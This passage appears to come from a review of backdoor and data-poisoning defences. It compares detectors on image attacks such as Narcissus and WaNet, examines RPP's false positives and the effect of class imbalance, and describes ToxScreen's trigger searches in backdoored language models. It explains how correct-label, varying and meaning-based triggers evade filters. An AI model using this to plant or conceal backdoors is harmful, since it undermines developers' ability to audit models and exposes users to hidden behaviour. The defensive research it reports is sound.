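To sharpen the difference, Li, Koren and colleagues stop the model from fitting any example too well early in training by pushing an example's loss back up when it falls below 0.5. Poisoned examples tend to fall below 0.5 anyway, because the model learns them so quickly. The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10, and trains the model to unlearn them. If an attacker has poisoned only nine images, at least 491 of those set aside are clean.

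These signals create a conflict between strength and detectability. A trigger that a model learns from a few examples usually has a strong, simple link to the label, and the filters measure that link. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about false labels, which lead the model to overfit the trigger and predict the attacker's label with near certainty. The attack only needs that label to be the most probable one, so the extra confidence mainly helps defenders.

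### Detection rates by attack

Lin, Yu and colleagues tested 13 detectors, including their own, on ten attacks against CIFAR-10. Each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned images the detector flagged, then the share of clean images it flagged by mistake.

| Attack | Labels | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Learning speed | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
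| BadNets | False | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 86.4% / 3.9% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
| Blended picture | False | 91.8% / 4.9% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 90.2% / 10.3% | 98.8% / 6.1% |
| Noise that differs by image | False | 45.5% / 4.2% | 51.2% / 7.0% | 52.8% / 3.5% | 94.6% / 7.7% |
| Warping (WaNet) | False | 59.6% / 8.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 78.6% / 8.2% | 93.7% / 6.5% |
| Stripes | Correct | 61.0% / 20.1% | 78.9% / 10.4% | 85.1% / 8.3% | 98.5% / 3.2% |
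| Sleeper Agent | Correct | 61.3% / 5.1% | 45.6% / 17.9% | 20.3% / 1.7% | 95.0% / 16.2% |
| Narcissus | Correct | 12.1% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 1.8% / 2.8% | 96.1% / 19.6% |

The three older filters catch most of the poison when every poisoned image carries the same patch or picture. They do worse when the trigger varies, and they are nearly useless against Narcissus. Activation clustering flagged clean images almost three times as often as images poisoned by Narcissus, probably because the Narcissus pattern exaggerates features of the target class and so makes the poisoned images look like typical members of it. The learning-speed filter still found 85% of the images poisoned with stripes, which are also correctly labeled, so correct labels alone are not enough to evade it.

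Saha and colleagues had found a similar result with their hidden trigger. They ran the spectral filter only on the poisoned class, where 100 of the 800 images were poisoned, and let it flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half for one pair. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17.

Narcissus thus needs few poisoned images, keeps their labels correct and is nearly invisible to older filters, which is surprising given the conflict between strength and detectability. Newer detectors do find it. ASSET flagged 92.1% of the poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones, while TED flagged 91.7% of the poisoned images and 10.5% of the clean ones.

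RPP itself, Lin, Yu and colleagues' method, tests images one at a time. It trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to an image three times, and measures how far the predicted probabilities move:

ΔP(x) = average over the noise of the largest change in any class probability

A trigger keeps the prediction steady, so a low ΔP is suspicious. The developer sets the threshold using 100 images known to be clean, so that about 5% of them fall below it.

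In theory, the share of clean images flagged should then be at most 6% on average, but it was 19.6% in the Narcissus test. The guarantee assumes that the 100 reference images behave like the clean images under inspection. The preliminary model has trained on the inspected images but not on the reference images, so its predictions may be more certain for the inspected ones, which would lower their ΔP. If the same rates held for 25 Narcissus images among 50,000, RPP would catch 24 of them and discard about 9,800 clean images. ASSET would catch 23 and discard about 2,150, a loss that many developers could accept.

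All of these filters work less well when classes differ greatly in size. When the largest class had 100 times as many images as each of the others, spectral signatures detected 29.7% of the BadNets poison and the learning-speed filter detected none. Lin, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the use of statistics computed over a whole class, which a few poisoned images hardly change when that class dominates the dataset. RPP still detected all of the BadNets poison, but its detection rate for Narcissus fell to 67.4%. The same imbalance makes backdoors easier to plant, so an attacker can make the attack both stronger and harder to detect in such data.

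### Searching a language model for its trigger

A developer who no longer has the training data can search the finished model for backdoors instead. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to test how well this works. It assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests.

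The most successful method for finding the trigger was simple. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The test favours the defender because the list always contained the trigger. That is realistic for a one-token trigger, since a developer can try the whole vocabulary, but no list could cover every long phrase.

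A strong link between trigger and behaviour is again a disadvantage for the attacker, because it makes the trigger stand out in this search. The search can still miss the trigger in a model that misbehaves easily. In one model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also produced the attacker's answer, so the trigger's high rank was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues regard a model that misbehaves this easily as suspicious for that reason alone.

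Triggers defined by meaning evade the search in another way, by leaving no inserted token to find. One such backdoor made models write negatively about a named person whenever a conversation concerned that person. The strongest version for each of six models succeeded 55% to 100% of the time, compared with 22% to 82% for backdoors that unlocked harmful answers. The more complex trigger evidently did not seriously hinder the attack, although its effect cannot be isolated because the backdoors also produced different behaviour.

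Meaning-based triggers can also be imprecise. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, but it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time. Each accidental trigger gives a developer another chance to discover the backdoor. The backdoors that changed the models' tone also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by as much as 10 points, while average performance hardly changed. But Hughes and colleagues measured this shift against a matching clean model, which a developer auditing someone else's model would not normally have.
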